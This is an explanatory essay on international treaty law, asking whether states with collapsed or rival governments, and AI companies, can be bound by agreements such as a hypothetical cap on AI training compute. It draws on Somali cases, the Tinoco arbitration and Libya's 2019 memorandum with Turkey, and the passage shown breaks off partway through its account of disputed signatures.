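# Whether AI developers or states with unstable control can be parties to binding international agreements

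## What makes an international agreement binding, and on whom?

A treaty is an agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. Every state can make treaties, even one whose government controls very little, while even a powerful company generally cannot. This matters for artificial intelligence because companies train most of the leading general-purpose models, but proposals for binding limits on those models usually involve agreements signed by states.

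Suppose a government signs a treaty that caps the computing power anyone on its territory may use to train a single AI model. All other governments recognise it as the government of its state. The only laboratory in the country that could exceed the cap belongs to a private company, whose engineers start the training runs and whose managers hold the model files. The government has no inspectors who could tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. Six months later, the laboratory exceeds the cap. It is unclear who has broken a promise, or whether the government was ever able to make one.

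Baker (2024) pointed out in *International law and advanced AI* that corporate laboratories design nearly all of the most powerful models, train them on privately made chips and run them in commercial data centres. A binding regime would therefore need some way to place legal obligations on those laboratories. Baker expected states to do this through domestic law. A treaty could also place duties directly on corporations, though this is less common, and states would probably still do most of the enforcement.

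This question involves three separate concepts. Legal capacity is the legal standing to conclude a given kind of agreement. Authority to represent is a particular person's or government's power to express an entity's consent. Effective control is the actual ability to direct what happens, in this case in a training programme. In a well-run state the three usually coincide, so people seldom distinguish them, but each can exist without the other two.

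| Case | Capacity to make treaties | Authority to represent | Effective control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state whose last government has dissolved | Yes | Nobody has it | No |
| A province with no treaty power under its federal constitution, a governor who speaks for it, and a laboratory run from abroad | No | Yes, for the province | No |
| Engineers who have seized a training cluster | No | No | Yes |
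| The government that signed the cap | Yes, as a state | Yes | No |

### From signature to obligation

Most of the rules on making treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law. An agreement that meets this definition is a treaty even if it is called a "pact", an "accord" or a "memorandum". The convention applies only to written agreements, but an agreement does not have to be written to be binding. *Treaties as Binding International Obligation*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, quotes a standard American restatement of the law to the effect that oral agreements are just as binding, though harder to prove.

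The convention does not define a state. In ordinary legal usage, a state is a territory and its population under an organised government, able to deal with other states in its own name. A government is the people and offices that act for the state at a given time, but the state itself becomes the party to a treaty.

Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signature binds a state if the treaty gives it that effect or the negotiating states agreed that it should. Many important treaties also require ratification, by which the state confirms its consent to the other states. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. Under Article 18, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

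In the Vienna Convention, "ratification" means only an act towards other states, though people also use the word for the approval that a parliament or president gives at home. For example, according to SGGP's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*, Vietnam's president signed the ratification decision on 7 April 2026, and its ambassador handed the instrument to the United Nations on 17 April. Under the ordinary rule in Article 16 of the Vienna Convention, Vietnam's consent dates from 17 April.

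Under Article 2, a state is a party to a treaty only if it has consented to be bound *and* the treaty is in force for that state. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, strictly speaking has no parties, because it is not in force. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 178 under "number of parties" for that treaty, but a footnote explains that it is not in force and that the figure counts states that have deposited their consent.

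The 1969 convention is in force and had 119 parties by the United Nations' count in the summer of 2026, including China, which acceded in 1997, but not the United States. The United States signed on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon asked for consent to ratification in the papers printed as the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate never gave it. Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, the Dutch government's register of parties, listed no American ratification in July 2026. The American absence matters less than it otherwise would because the State Department regards many of the convention's provisions as customary international law, as ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) notes. Custom consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law, and it binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty that restates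 it.

### Who can make a treaty

The full text of Article 6 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is "Every State possesses capacity to conclude treaties." It sets no conditions about the quality of a state's government, its hold on its territory or its ability to deliver. When the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the text, debated the provision, one member seriously doubted that it was worth keeping. He thought that in a convention confined to treaties between states, it was nearly redundant to state that states can make treaties. He had a point, but the word "every" is still useful to weak or divided states because it makes explicit that they have this capacity too.

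An earlier draft of Article 6 had a second paragraph, under which members of a federal union could have treaty-making capacity if the federal constitution allowed it, and within the limits it set. *Constitutional Subdivisions of States or Unions and their Capacity to conclude Treaties* (Steinberger, 1967) examines that paragraph. The final article does not include it.

The convention applies only to treaties between states. According to Dobbert's *Evolution of the Treaty-Making Capacity of International Organizations*, all four jurists who successively led the drafting between 1950 and 1966 wanted to include the treaties of international organisations, but the Commission decided that this would complicate and delay the work. At the diplomatic conference, some delegations again tried to widen the scope, but they withdrew their amendments.

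Article 3 is what survived of the wider ambition. It concerns agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", or among such subjects, meaning entities other than states that hold rights and duties under international law in their own name. The convention does not apply to these agreements, but Article 3 preserves whatever legal force they have anyway. Any rule of the convention that would bind the participants independently, for instance as custom, still binds them. If two states and another subject join the same agreement, the convention still governs relations between the two states.

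Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements that already have it, but it doesn't give an armed group, an AI company, or any other entity the capacity to make them. Rules outside the convention determine whether an entity is a subject of international law, and for which agreements. The answer may differ between an armed group and a company.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) covers treaties made by international organisations. "Organisation" here means an intergovernmental one, so an industry association does not qualify, however international its membership. Much of the text repeats the 1969 rules with small changes. The largest difference is in Article 6, under which an organisation's capacity to make treaties depends on its founding instrument and other rules, whereas a state has that capacity because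 it is a state. An international AI agency set up by states could therefore sign inspection agreements in its own name only to the extent that its members had allowed it to.

The 1986 convention is not in force. It needs the consent of 35 states, and the United Nations, which keeps the treaty and receives instruments of consent as its depositary, notes that organisations do not count towards that total. The UN record lists 32 states. Portugal, which acceded in 2021, appears only in the more recent list, Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties between States and International Organizations*, so the two lists together give 33 states, two short of the requirement. The Overheid.nl list showed no date of entry into force in June 2026. Twelve organisations have also joined, including the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

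The practical loss is modest because organisations had been concluding treaties for decades before 1986. According to Dobbert, this practice was already so extensive by the early 1950s that their capacity to conclude treaties was widely accepted.

### Who can sign for a state

A state consents to a treaty through a person, who normally proves their authority with a document called "full powers". In it, the competent authority of the state names who may negotiate, adopt or consent to the treaty on the state's behalf. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need this document for any step. Ambassadors may adopt the text of a treaty with the country where they serve, and delegates to a conference may adopt the text negotiated there, but neither office alone authorizes them to consent to be bound. A person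 may also represent a state without full powers if the practice of the states concerned, or other circumstances, show that those states intended to accept that person as its representative.

Neither a minister for technology nor the director of a national AI institute is on the list of officials who can represent a state without full powers. But the definition of full powers refers only to "a person or persons", so a state could in principle give them to the chief executive of its leading AI company. The chief executive's signature would then bind the state, but it would not make the company a party.

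Under Article 8, a signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. This helps little when nobody can say who speaks for the state. Separate rules apply when a properly authorised representative gives defective consent, for example under coercion.

States have disputed both whether an entity can make treaties and who can act for it. When Palestine acceded to the 1969 convention in 2014, Canada, which did not then recognise it as a state, objected that it did not meet the criteria of statehood and so could not accede. Bulgaria protested against South Korea's signature because, it said, the authorities in Seoul could not speak on behalf of Korea. That dispute was over who represented Korea, not whether Korea could make treaties, and Bulgaria withdrew the protest in 2002. In the statements reproduced on Overheid.nl, neither government based its objection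 on the other side's ability to carry out the treaty.

### What a party then owes

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform.

In the case of the training cap, the government cannot defend itself by explaining that its parliament never passed a statute on data-centre inspections, or that a court struck the statute down, because those are facts about its internal law. In a declaration attached to the 1986 convention, Colombia accepted the equivalent rule on the understanding that its courts could still review the constitutionality of laws adopting treaties. It also specified that its representative can consent to a treaty only after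 Congress has approved it and the Constitutional Court has reviewed it. This makes a conflict between the treaty and domestic law less likely, because the court can object before the state is bound.

Whether the government is in breach also depends on what it promised. If it promised that no run on its territory would exceed the cap, the laboratory's run puts it in breach, regardless of who ordered the run. If it promised only to pass a law and make reasonable efforts to enforce it, an honest but failed attempt may be enough. Article 27 does not settle what happens when the government has the right laws but cannot make anyone obey them. Being unable to enforce a law is a different excuse from not having one, and it is much harder to judge.

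### Treaty, contract and pledge

The most useful way to tell treaties from other formal signed documents is to look at what happens when someone breaks them.

A state that breaks a treaty commits a wrong under international law. The other parties may demand that it stop and make good the damage, and if the breach is serious enough they may suspend or end the treaty. They may not be able to take the dispute to court, however, because international courts generally need the consent of the states involved. Several states insisted on this requirement when they joined the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Armenia, for example, declared that disputes over the invalidity or termination of treaties may go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agrees in that particular case. States also sometimes violate obligations that are binding. Koplow (2013), a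 former arms-control counsel at the US Department of Defense, described three "blatant" American violations, which involved the Chemical Weapons Convention, the convention on consular relations, and the payment of dues to the United Nations.

A contract is binding under the law of a particular country, which the signatories usually name in the text. Companies can sign contracts with each other and with governments. If one side defaults, the other can sue or go to arbitration and win damages or sometimes an order to perform, and a court can seize a company's assets to satisfy the judgment. This often makes a commercial contract easier to enforce than a treaty. But normally only the signatories can enforce it, a government that defaults may claim immunity, and a legislature can change the law that governs it.

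A non-binding instrument, such as a declaration or a voluntary pledge, creates no legal obligation. Breaking one has political consequences, such as embarrassment, angry partners, and perhaps other signatories dropping their own promises. It may also violate another law, as when a company misleads its customers about safety tests it publicly promised to run. Most international initiatives on AI were non-binding when Baker surveyed them in 2024.

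A neighbouring state that learns of the forbidden training run has a claim under the treaty against the government, but not against the laboratory, which never became a party. If the government had also made the laboratory accept the cap by contract, the government could sue the laboratory, but the neighbour would normally have to persuade the government to sue. If there is no treaty or contract, only a pledge on the laboratory's website, the neighbour can complain but has no legal claim.

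## Does a state stay bound when its government loses control?

A state nearly always stays bound. The state itself is the party to a treaty, so the treaty stays in force when the government that signed it loses control of the country, or even ceases to exist. While the disorder lasts, the state may have a good excuse for not meeting its obligations, but under international law that excuse is rarely grounds for ending the treaty.

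Somalia is the standard example. An uprising overthrew President Siad Barre in January 1991. The movements that had combined against him then fought each other, and no central government controlled the country for most of the next two decades. An English court and later the International Court of Justice (the UN court for disputes between states) had to decide who could act for Somalia in those years.

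### Why a state outlives its government

A territory normally needs an effective government to become a state, but lawyers apply that test much less strictly once it is one. Woolaver, in *State Failure, Sovereign Equality and Non-Intervention*, describes a presumption in international law that states continue. She defines a failed state as one whose government has little or no control over its territory. On the traditional view she sets out, this is a failure of the government, not of the state. The state keeps its rights even if nobody can exercise them.

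Even new states have not always needed an effective government. Moscoso de la Cuba (2011), in *The statehood of 'collapsed' states in Public International Law*, compares Finland with the Congo. Finland declared independence from Russia in 1917, amid revolution and foreign intervention. Jurists appointed by the League of Nations later concluded that it had not definitely become a state until its authorities could assert themselves throughout the territory without foreign troops. The Congo became independent in 1960 with secessionist movements in its provinces and a central government split into two factions, each claiming to be the lawful government. The United Nations admitted it without dissent. Moscoso de la Cuba attributes the difference to the principle of self-determination, under which a colony's lack of preparation was no longer a reason to delay its independence. If a state can be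 created with so little government, it would be strange for an existing state to cease to exist because it had lost its government.

### A state with nobody to act for it

The distinction between a state and its government became a practical problem in an English court case over a cargo of rice. The Republic of Somalia bought the rice early in 1991 for delivery to Mogadishu, but fighting in the city prevented the ship from unloading. According to the summary of the Queen's Bench Division's decision in *Aleko Maritime Co. Ltd. v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey Suisse S.A* (1991), Somalia's purported head representative to the United Nations told the ship to take the rice to West Africa instead, and other Somali interests challenged the instruction. The cargo's buyers paid for it, and the net proceeds, about $2.35 million, went into an account held by the court.

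In March 1992, Mr Justice Hobhouse of the Queen's Bench Division ruled in *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A. and Others* on whether anyone had the authority to collect money that undisputedly belonged to the Republic of Somalia.

An interim government claimed to be the government of Somalia. Six Somali groupings had agreed on its president in July 1991 at a conference in Djibouti attended by seventeen foreign states and international bodies. It could not operate in Mogadishu, so its prime minister worked from a hotel in Riyadh. Its solicitors wanted the money for famine relief, and another judge had provisionally ordered that they receive $2 million of it. Fatuma Isaak Bihi, whom Barre's government had appointed ambassador to the United Nations, objected. She asked the court to keep the money until Somalia had a government, and to let her join the case as Somalia's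 representative. These requests conflicted, because if Somalia had no government, nobody could have authorised her to represent it. Hobhouse refused to let her join.

He then said that a court deciding whether a government exists should consider whether the claimant is the constitutional government, how much administrative control it has over the territory and how stable that control is, and what dealings it has with the British government. In marginal cases, the court should also consider how widely other states recognise it. The interim government failed on all of the main points. Hobhouse concluded that the Republic of Somalia "currently has no government", and the money stayed in court. ICLR, a publisher of English law reports, notes that a later decision in the litigation between Kuwait Airways and Iraqi Airways approved his reasoning.

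Hobhouse also distinguished a constitutional government, which may keep its status for some time after it loses control, from an insurgent regime, which has to establish control before it counts as a government.

The case is good but limited evidence that a state can exist with no one to act for it. The English court was deciding who could receive a payment. No one argued that Somalia had ceased to exist, and Hobhouse took its existence for granted. In January 1992 the Security Council had acted on a "request by Somalia" that apparently came from the same prime minister in Riyadh. The Council and the court both assumed that Somalia existed, but they treated the man who claimed to speak for it very differently. Such disagreements become sharper when two governments claim the same state.

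### Somalia's promise to Kenya

In 2009 Kenya needed the consent of Somalia's Transitional Federal Government to have its continental shelf claim examined. A coastal state that wants to fix the limits of its shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must submit its case to an expert commission set up under the law of the sea convention, and the deadline for both countries was 13 May 2009. Their claims overlapped, and the commission does not examine claims to a disputed area unless every state in the dispute agrees. With help from a Norwegian diplomat, the two sides drew up a memorandum in which each consented to the other's submission.

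On 6 April 2009 Somalia's prime minister signed full powers authorising his minister for national planning to sign the memorandum. The minister signed it in Nairobi the next day, alongside Kenya's foreign minister. The memorandum's last paragraph provided that it would enter into force on signature. Kenya had it registered with the United Nations in June.

On 1 August Somalia's transitional parliament debated and rejected the memorandum. The prime minister still repeated Somalia's consent in a letter to the UN Secretary-General on 19 August. But in a letter dated 10 October, he reported the parliament's vote and asked the UN to treat the memorandum as "non-actionable". Somalia's UN mission did not forward the October letter until March 2010.

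The memorandum reached the International Court of Justice through a lawsuit about the maritime boundary itself, which Somalia brought in 2014. Kenya objected that the two states had already agreed in the memorandum to settle the boundary in another way. In the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation in the Indian Ocean (Somalia v. Kenya)* (2017), the judges therefore asked first whether the memorandum was a treaty in force, and they worked through that question from paragraph 36 to paragraph 50.

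The International Court of Justice first considered whether the memorandum between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty. Neither state had joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so the court applied customary international law, which defines a treaty in the same way, and found that the memorandum fitted that definition. The clause on entry into force indicated that the two states meant it to be binding, and Somalia did not protest against its registration for almost five years.

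The judges next considered whether the Somali minister who signed had the authority to do so. A planning minister needs full powers (formal written authority) to bind his state, and the prime minister had given him these on 6 April 2009. In 2014 Somalia's foreign minister complained that the planning minister had produced no proper documents in Nairobi, but by the time of the hearings Somalia no longer seemed to contest the point.

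Somalia argued that its parliament had to ratify the memorandum. The Court answered that the two states had chosen to be bound by signature alone. Neither the memorandum nor the full powers mentioned ratification. Somalia's foreign minister had also claimed that the planning minister told the Kenyans in person that ratification was required, but Kenya denied this and the Court found no evidence for it. Such a remark would in any case have contradicted the memorandum he was about to sign.

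### When a breach of the constitution counts

The remaining argument was that Somalia's own law had made the signature insufficient. The Transitional Federal Charter, which applied from 2004 to 2012, let the president sign binding agreements on condition that parliament later ratified them. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not escape a treaty by arguing that its consent violated its internal law on who can conclude treaties, unless the violation was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice.

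Somalia could easily meet the second condition. In an earlier case between Cameroon and Nigeria, the Court had accepted that rules on the authority to sign treaties are constitutional rules of fundamental importance. It was harder to show that the violation was manifest. In the same case, the Court had held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that states have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutions. The Court therefore saw no reason to suppose that Kenya knew the minister's signature might not be enough under Somali law. It did not examine how well known the Charter was in Nairobi.

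The Court also relied on Article 45, under which a state that knows about a defect in its consent can lose the right to challenge the treaty if it then behaves as if the treaty were valid. The prime minister's letter of 19 August, written less than three weeks after parliament's vote, looked very much like such behaviour. Somalia had also never notified Kenya directly of any defect. The memorandum was therefore a valid treaty and bound Somalia.

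When a fragile government faces an assertive parliament, the effect of a hostile vote depends on how the treaty is drafted. The vote prevents the state from becoming bound if the treaty itself requires ratification, but it comes too late if the treaty took effect on signature four months earlier.

### The question nobody put to the Court

The International Court of Justice recorded both sides' arguments in some detail, and neither side argued that the Transitional Federal Government controlled too little of Somalia to promise anything. Somalia's arguments concerned ratification and, before the hearings, the minister's papers. Somalia did not ask the judges to declare the memorandum invalid. It told them they did not need to decide whether the memorandum was valid, because it was not an agreement on how to settle the boundary. The judges decided the question anyway, but they agreed with Somalia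 about what the memorandum meant, so Kenya's objection failed and Somalia's lawsuit went ahead. The objection would also have failed if the memorandum had been void.

The judgment supports the view that weak control does not affect a treaty's validity, but only by implication, because no one asked the Court to decide that question and it did not. The Court plainly saw nothing odd in a transitional government binding Somalia, and it would probably have mentioned a minimum level of control if it thought the law required one.

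The promise was also easy for a weak government to keep. The Transitional Federal Government only had to send papers to New York and not object to Kenya's, which it could do without controlling the country's territory. The case is much weaker evidence about promises that depend on control of territory, such as promises to disarm people, inspect buildings or police a coastline.

Somalia did not keep even this easy promise, because its government changed its mind, which had nothing to do with losing control. In February 2014 Somalia objected to the commission's consideration of Kenya's claim. The commission set the claim aside and took it up again only after Somalia withdrew its objection in July 2015.

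### Excuses for not performing

A state that has lost control of its territory will often be unable to do what it promised. It can make several pleas, which differ in what it must prove and in what happens to the treaty if the plea succeeds.

| Plea | What the state must show | Effect on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility (Article 61 of the Vienna Convention) | An object indispensable for carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared | The state may end the treaty or withdraw. If the impossibility is temporary, it may only suspend the treaty |
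| Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62) | An unforeseen change removed an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transformed what remains to be done | The state may end, leave or suspend the treaty |
| Force majeure | An irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control made performance materially impossible | The treaty continues, but the failure to perform is not a wrong |
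| Necessity | Breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger | The same as for force majeure |

The leading case on the two Vienna Convention pleas concerns a dam project on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and operate a joint system of locks, known as the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project. Hungary abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia began an alternative scheme on its own territory that would divert most of the river. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. It pleaded necessity, impossibility and changed circumstances, along with Czechoslovakia's breaches and new environmental law. The International Court of Justice rejected all these grounds in 1997.

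In interpreting Article 61, on impossibility, the Court considered a proposal that the drafting states had rejected at the Vienna conference. Some delegations wanted the article to cover a state that could not make payments because of serious financial difficulties. The conference accepted that such a state might be excused for not paying, but would not let it end or suspend the treaty. Hungary argued that the indispensable "object" in Article 61 could be a legal arrangement as well as a physical thing, and that the joint investment it had agreed to no longer existed. The Court did not decide whether the term covered legal arrangements, because it found that this one had not definitively ceased to exist. It added that if joint operation had become impossible, that was originally because Hungary had not done its share of the construction, and a state cannot rely on Article 61 when its own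 breach caused the impossibility.

The Court rejected Hungary's plea of changed circumstances, even though communist rule had collapsed in both countries and markets had replaced their planned economies. It accepted that politics had been relevant to the making of the treaty. But the treaty was about energy, floods and navigation, and the Court did not consider the political conditions of 1977 closely enough linked to those aims to be an essential basis of consent. It also held that this plea should succeed only in exceptional cases, and that the treaty had survived breaches by both sides.

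If an armed group seized the province with the country's only large data centre, the government that promised to cap AI training runs could try these pleas. Impossibility looks unpromising because the data centre still exists and the government may recover it, so the most it could hope for is suspension. The argument from changed circumstances is somewhat better than Hungary's was. Control over data centres is close to the whole purpose of such a treaty, so a court might accept that it was an essential basis of consent. But the change must also have been unforeseen, which is hard to claim if all the parties knew when they signed that the government was shaky. The change must also radically transform the obligation, and here the government has the same obligation as before, though it is much harder to carry out.

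Force majeure suits the government's situation better. It comes from a separate set of rules, the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, and courts often rely on them as a statement of customary law. Article 23 covers force majeure, and its official commentary gives the loss of part of a state's territory to an insurrection as an example. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk of it. A government might therefore have trouble using the plea if it left the data centre unguarded after repeated warnings, or if it had promised in the treaty to keep the site secure whatever happened.

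A successful plea excuses the state only temporarily. The International Court of Justice said in the Danube case, which concerned necessity, that a treaty may lie "dormant" while the emergency lasts, but the duty to comply revives when it ends. The same logic applies to force majeure, so once the government recovers the province, it has to enforce the cap again.

### Who answers for militias and rebels

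Excuses concern what the state itself failed to do, but when a government loses control, other people often act in its place. The rules of attribution determine whether their conduct counts as the state's. A state is generally not responsible for what private persons do, including rebels. Articles 9 and 10 contain the exceptions that matter when authority breaks down.

Under Article 9, the conduct of people who take over public functions counts as the state's if they are in fact exercising governmental authority, if the official authorities are absent or not doing their job, and if the circumstances called for somebody to exercise that authority. The International Law Commission illustrates this with the *Yeager* case. Immediately after the Iranian revolution, Revolutionary Guards carried out immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport. A tribunal set up to hear claims between Iran and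 the United States held Iran responsible for what they did. It reasoned that even if the new government had not authorised the Guards, they had at least exercised governmental authority in the absence of officials, in operations that the government must have known about and had not specifically opposed.

It is less clear how far Article 9 reaches in a case like Somalia's. According to the Commission's commentary, the article covers total collapse of the state's machinery as well as partial collapse and the loss of a particular locality. But the commentary also describes these cases as presupposing a government in office, with irregulars taking its place or supplementing its work. These statements are hard to reconcile when there is no government. On a broad reading, a Somali militia that ran a port and inspected cargo in the 1990s could have made Somalia responsible for its inspections. Article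 9 would not have applied if the same militia had robbed a ship, because robbery is not a governmental function.

Under Article 10, responsibility for rebels' conduct depends on who wins. If the rebels lose, their conduct during the struggle is not the state's. The state may still answer for its own failures, and the Commission quotes an arbitral ruling that a government escapes responsibility for rebels only if it showed good faith and was not negligent in suppressing them. If the rebels become the new government, their movement's conduct during the struggle and the acts of the government they overthrew both count as conduct of the state. If they create a new state instead, the new state answers for their conduct. The Commission reasons that the winning movement and the new government are in substance the same organisation, so it would be anomalous for it to escape responsibility by winning.

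The rebels in the province with the data centre would therefore have reason to pay attention to a treaty they never signed. Suppose they train a model above the cap during the war. If they lose, the training run is not an act of the state, though the state may still be responsible if the old government did too little to prevent it. If they become the new government, the run counts as an act of the state and violates the treaty. The treaty still binds the state they now govern because, in the Commission's words, it "remains the same State" despite the changes in its institutions.

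No faction won control of Somalia in the 1990s, so under Article 10 the country's creditors and neighbours could hold nobody responsible for most of what the factions did. The Somali state's obligations continued throughout, but for long periods hardly anyone's conduct could be attributed to it.

### Is it a fiction to bind a helpless state?

One objection is that it seems pointless to describe a state as bound by anything if it has no government, courts or police. Hendrix (2006), in *Law Without State*, argued that international law presumes that one government will closely follow another, and has little to offer when none does. By the end of 2004, thirteen attempts to form a Somali government had failed. Hendrix doubted the value of agreements made by transitional governments, and pointed out that Somalia belonged to the African Union only through a government that had never taken power.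 Some private business continued. In 2004, Coca-Cola signed a franchise agreement with a Somali bottling company whose almost four hundred shareholders came from all of the country's clans. But Somalia had no national court to enforce such a contract, and no recognised authority with which a foreign government could negotiate.

Hendrix also drew on the legal scholar Krystyna Marek, who held that a state exists only where an independent legal order is effective throughout a defined territory, and that it ceases to exist when that order breaks down from within. By this test, Somalia probably stopped being a state sometime in the 1990s.

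Part of Hendrix's objection is weak because much of the doctrine he found inadequate concerns the succession of states, where one state replaces another, and no other state replaced Somalia. He compared Somalia to Finland after the First World War, but the League's jurists were asking when Finland had first become a state, not whether an existing state had lost its statehood. In 2017, eleven years after he wrote, the International Court of Justice treated a transitional government's signature as capable of binding Somalia. His point about enforcement still holds, because a judgment against a state cannot be enforced while that state has no government.

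The case for holding that a state survives the collapse of its government is that it would otherwise lose its legal protection against invasion just when it had no army to defend it, and its people would be the first to suffer. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some writers held that anarchy ended statehood. As Woolaver recounts, they concluded that foreign powers could then lawfully use force in the territory. One of them, Thomas Baty, thought it unreasonable to expect other countries to watch anarchy develop "with folded hands".

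If a state's treaties lapsed when it failed, someone would also have to decide which states had failed, and no agreed test exists. Woolaver describes a CIA-sponsored task force that found fewer than twenty state failures between 1955 and 1998 when it counted only collapses of central authority lasting several years, and 136 after it adopted a wider definition. A state's neighbours could therefore choose whichever definition suited them.

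Somalia's continued legal existence also preserved its property. Hobhouse could keep the rice money safe from every faction because it belonged to the Republic, a legal person that none of them controlled. If the Republic had ceased to exist, he would have had to decide who else owned the money.

Creditors and treaty partners also benefit when a state continues to exist legally. Hendrix noted that when a debtor is legally extinguished, its lenders are left with only an "equitable interest in the money advanced", which is a moral claim more than a debt. If the state continues, its next functioning government owes the debt. That government also cannot disown its predecessors' treaties on the grounds that they had lost control of the country when payments or reports fell due.

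The population bears the burden of this continuity, which protects people more reliably from foreign powers than from the obligations their own rulers incur. Somalis who had no say in what Barre or any later government promised are still citizens of the state that made those promises. If rebels win a civil war, the whole country is responsible for what they did while fighting for power.

The objection is therefore stronger against some treaties than others. A lender can wait for repayment, so a debtor that may recover in twenty years is far better than no debtor. But an obligation that revives when order returns may be of no use to a state that needs someone to guard a weapons store or stop a training run this week.

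## Who can sign for a state with rival or captive governments?

When two governments claim the same state, lawyers use two tests to decide which of them may sign for it. Under the effective control test, the government is whoever runs the country, however they came to power. Under the recognition test, it is whoever other states accept as the government. The two tests give the same answer for most states. When they do not, no central authority chooses between the claimants, so whether a signature is accepted depends largely on which court, organisation or treaty partner receives it.

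The control test rewards successful coups. The recognition test can give several answers at once, because each state recognises governments for its own reasons. In the Somali rice case, Hobhouse gave weight to recognition by other states only in marginal cases.

### Tinoco and the test of control

The leading case on the control test arose from a coup in Costa Rica. In January 1917 the Secretary of War, Federico Tinoco, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González. He then held an election, which he won by about 61,000 votes to 259, and brought in a new constitution. He governed until August 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe, and his government fell the next month. The restored government passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled Tinoco's contracts with private persons and some of the currency he had issued. The law left the Royal Bank of Canada with 998,000 colones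 in worthless notes and took away a British-owned oil company's concession. Britain took up both claims, and the two countries chose William Howard Taft, Chief Justice and former president of the United States, as sole arbitrator.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never headed a government, because he took power in violation of the constitution of 1871. Taft rejected this in his award, the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). He reasoned that no revolution could create a new government if that government had to comply with the constitution it had overthrown. Taft asked instead whether everyone within the government's reach accepted its control, and whether any opposing force claimed to be the government. For two years the courts had sat, Congress had passed laws and no rival had held any ground in Costa Rica. Taft concluded that Tinoco had led an actual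 sovereign government.

Costa Rica also pointed to other states' refusal to recognise Tinoco. Twenty states had recognised him, but the United States had refused, and Britain, France and Italy had followed its lead. As a result, Costa Rica could not sign the Treaty of Versailles, even though Tinoco had declared war on Germany. Taft treated recognition as evidence of control. A refusal is good evidence that a government lacks control if that is the reason for the refusal. The United States had refused because it disapproved of the coup, so its refusal proved little about who ran the country. Taft also allowed Britain to change its position, because Costa Rica had not relied on the earlier refusal in a way that made Britain's claim unfair.

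In a 1907 treaty, the five Central American republics promised not to recognise any government that arose from a coup until free elections had reorganised the country. Taft held that their agreement could not change the general rule, and added that all of them except Nicaragua had recognised Tinoco after his election anyway.

The award supports the view that a dictator can bind his state even when many other states refuse to recognize him. But it concerned contracts, and Taft dealt with treaties only by quoting the scholar Edwin Borchard, who wrote that the treaties of a government in general control are usually valid. Tinoco also had no rival in Costa Rica, so Taft did not have to choose between two governments that each had some claim to the country.

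### Three disputed signatures

Three more recent disputes involved that choice.

| | Who signed | What the signatory controlled | Who objected | What treaty bodies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2019 | The internationally recognised interim government in Tripoli | Part of western Libya | The rival parliament in the east, and other states in the region | The United Nations registered the agreement |
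| Venezuela, 2019 | Juan Guaidó, whom the opposition-led legislature had named interim president | None of the main organs of government apart from that legislature | Nicolás Maduro's government | The regional organisation accepted the ratification, and a court upheld it in 2025 |
| Myanmar, 2021 | The acting president of a government formed by politicians whom the army had deposed | Neither the capital nor the central administration | The military, which claimed to be the government itself | The International Criminal Court confirmed receipt |

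#### Libya's maritime memorandum

After elections in 2014, Libya had one centre of power in Tripoli and another in the east, where the House of Representatives was allied with General Khalifa Haftar. On 27 November 2019, the Government of National Accord in Tripoli signed a memorandum with Turkey that set a maritime boundary between the two countries. According to the registration record in the United Nations' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2019), the agreement entered into force on 8 December, and Turkey registered it three days later. Registration makes a treaty public, but it does not mean that UN officials have certified that the right government signed it.

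The coast that faces Turkey lies in eastern Libya, outside Tripoli's control, so the Tripoli government had a weak claim to sign under the control test, though a strong one under the recognition test. Its opponents mostly made a constitutional argument. Aguila Saleh, the speaker of the eastern House, said the memorandum was void because the House had never approved it. This resembles Somalia's argument against Kenya, and a court would probably treat it the same way, by asking whether the defect should have been obvious to Turkey.

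Turkey's answer may have made its position worse. Libya Update's *Turkish Foreign Minister* reported that Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, then foreign minister, told Turkish deputies that Libya's interim governments could not sign international agreements. He said they could sign memoranda, which did not need the Libyan parliament's approval. But a memorandum can be a treaty, as Somalia's was. If Libya's memorandum with Turkey is also a treaty, Çavuşoğlu came close to conceding that Turkey's partner had no authority to sign it. His later remark would not decide the case, because a court would ask what was evident in 2019.

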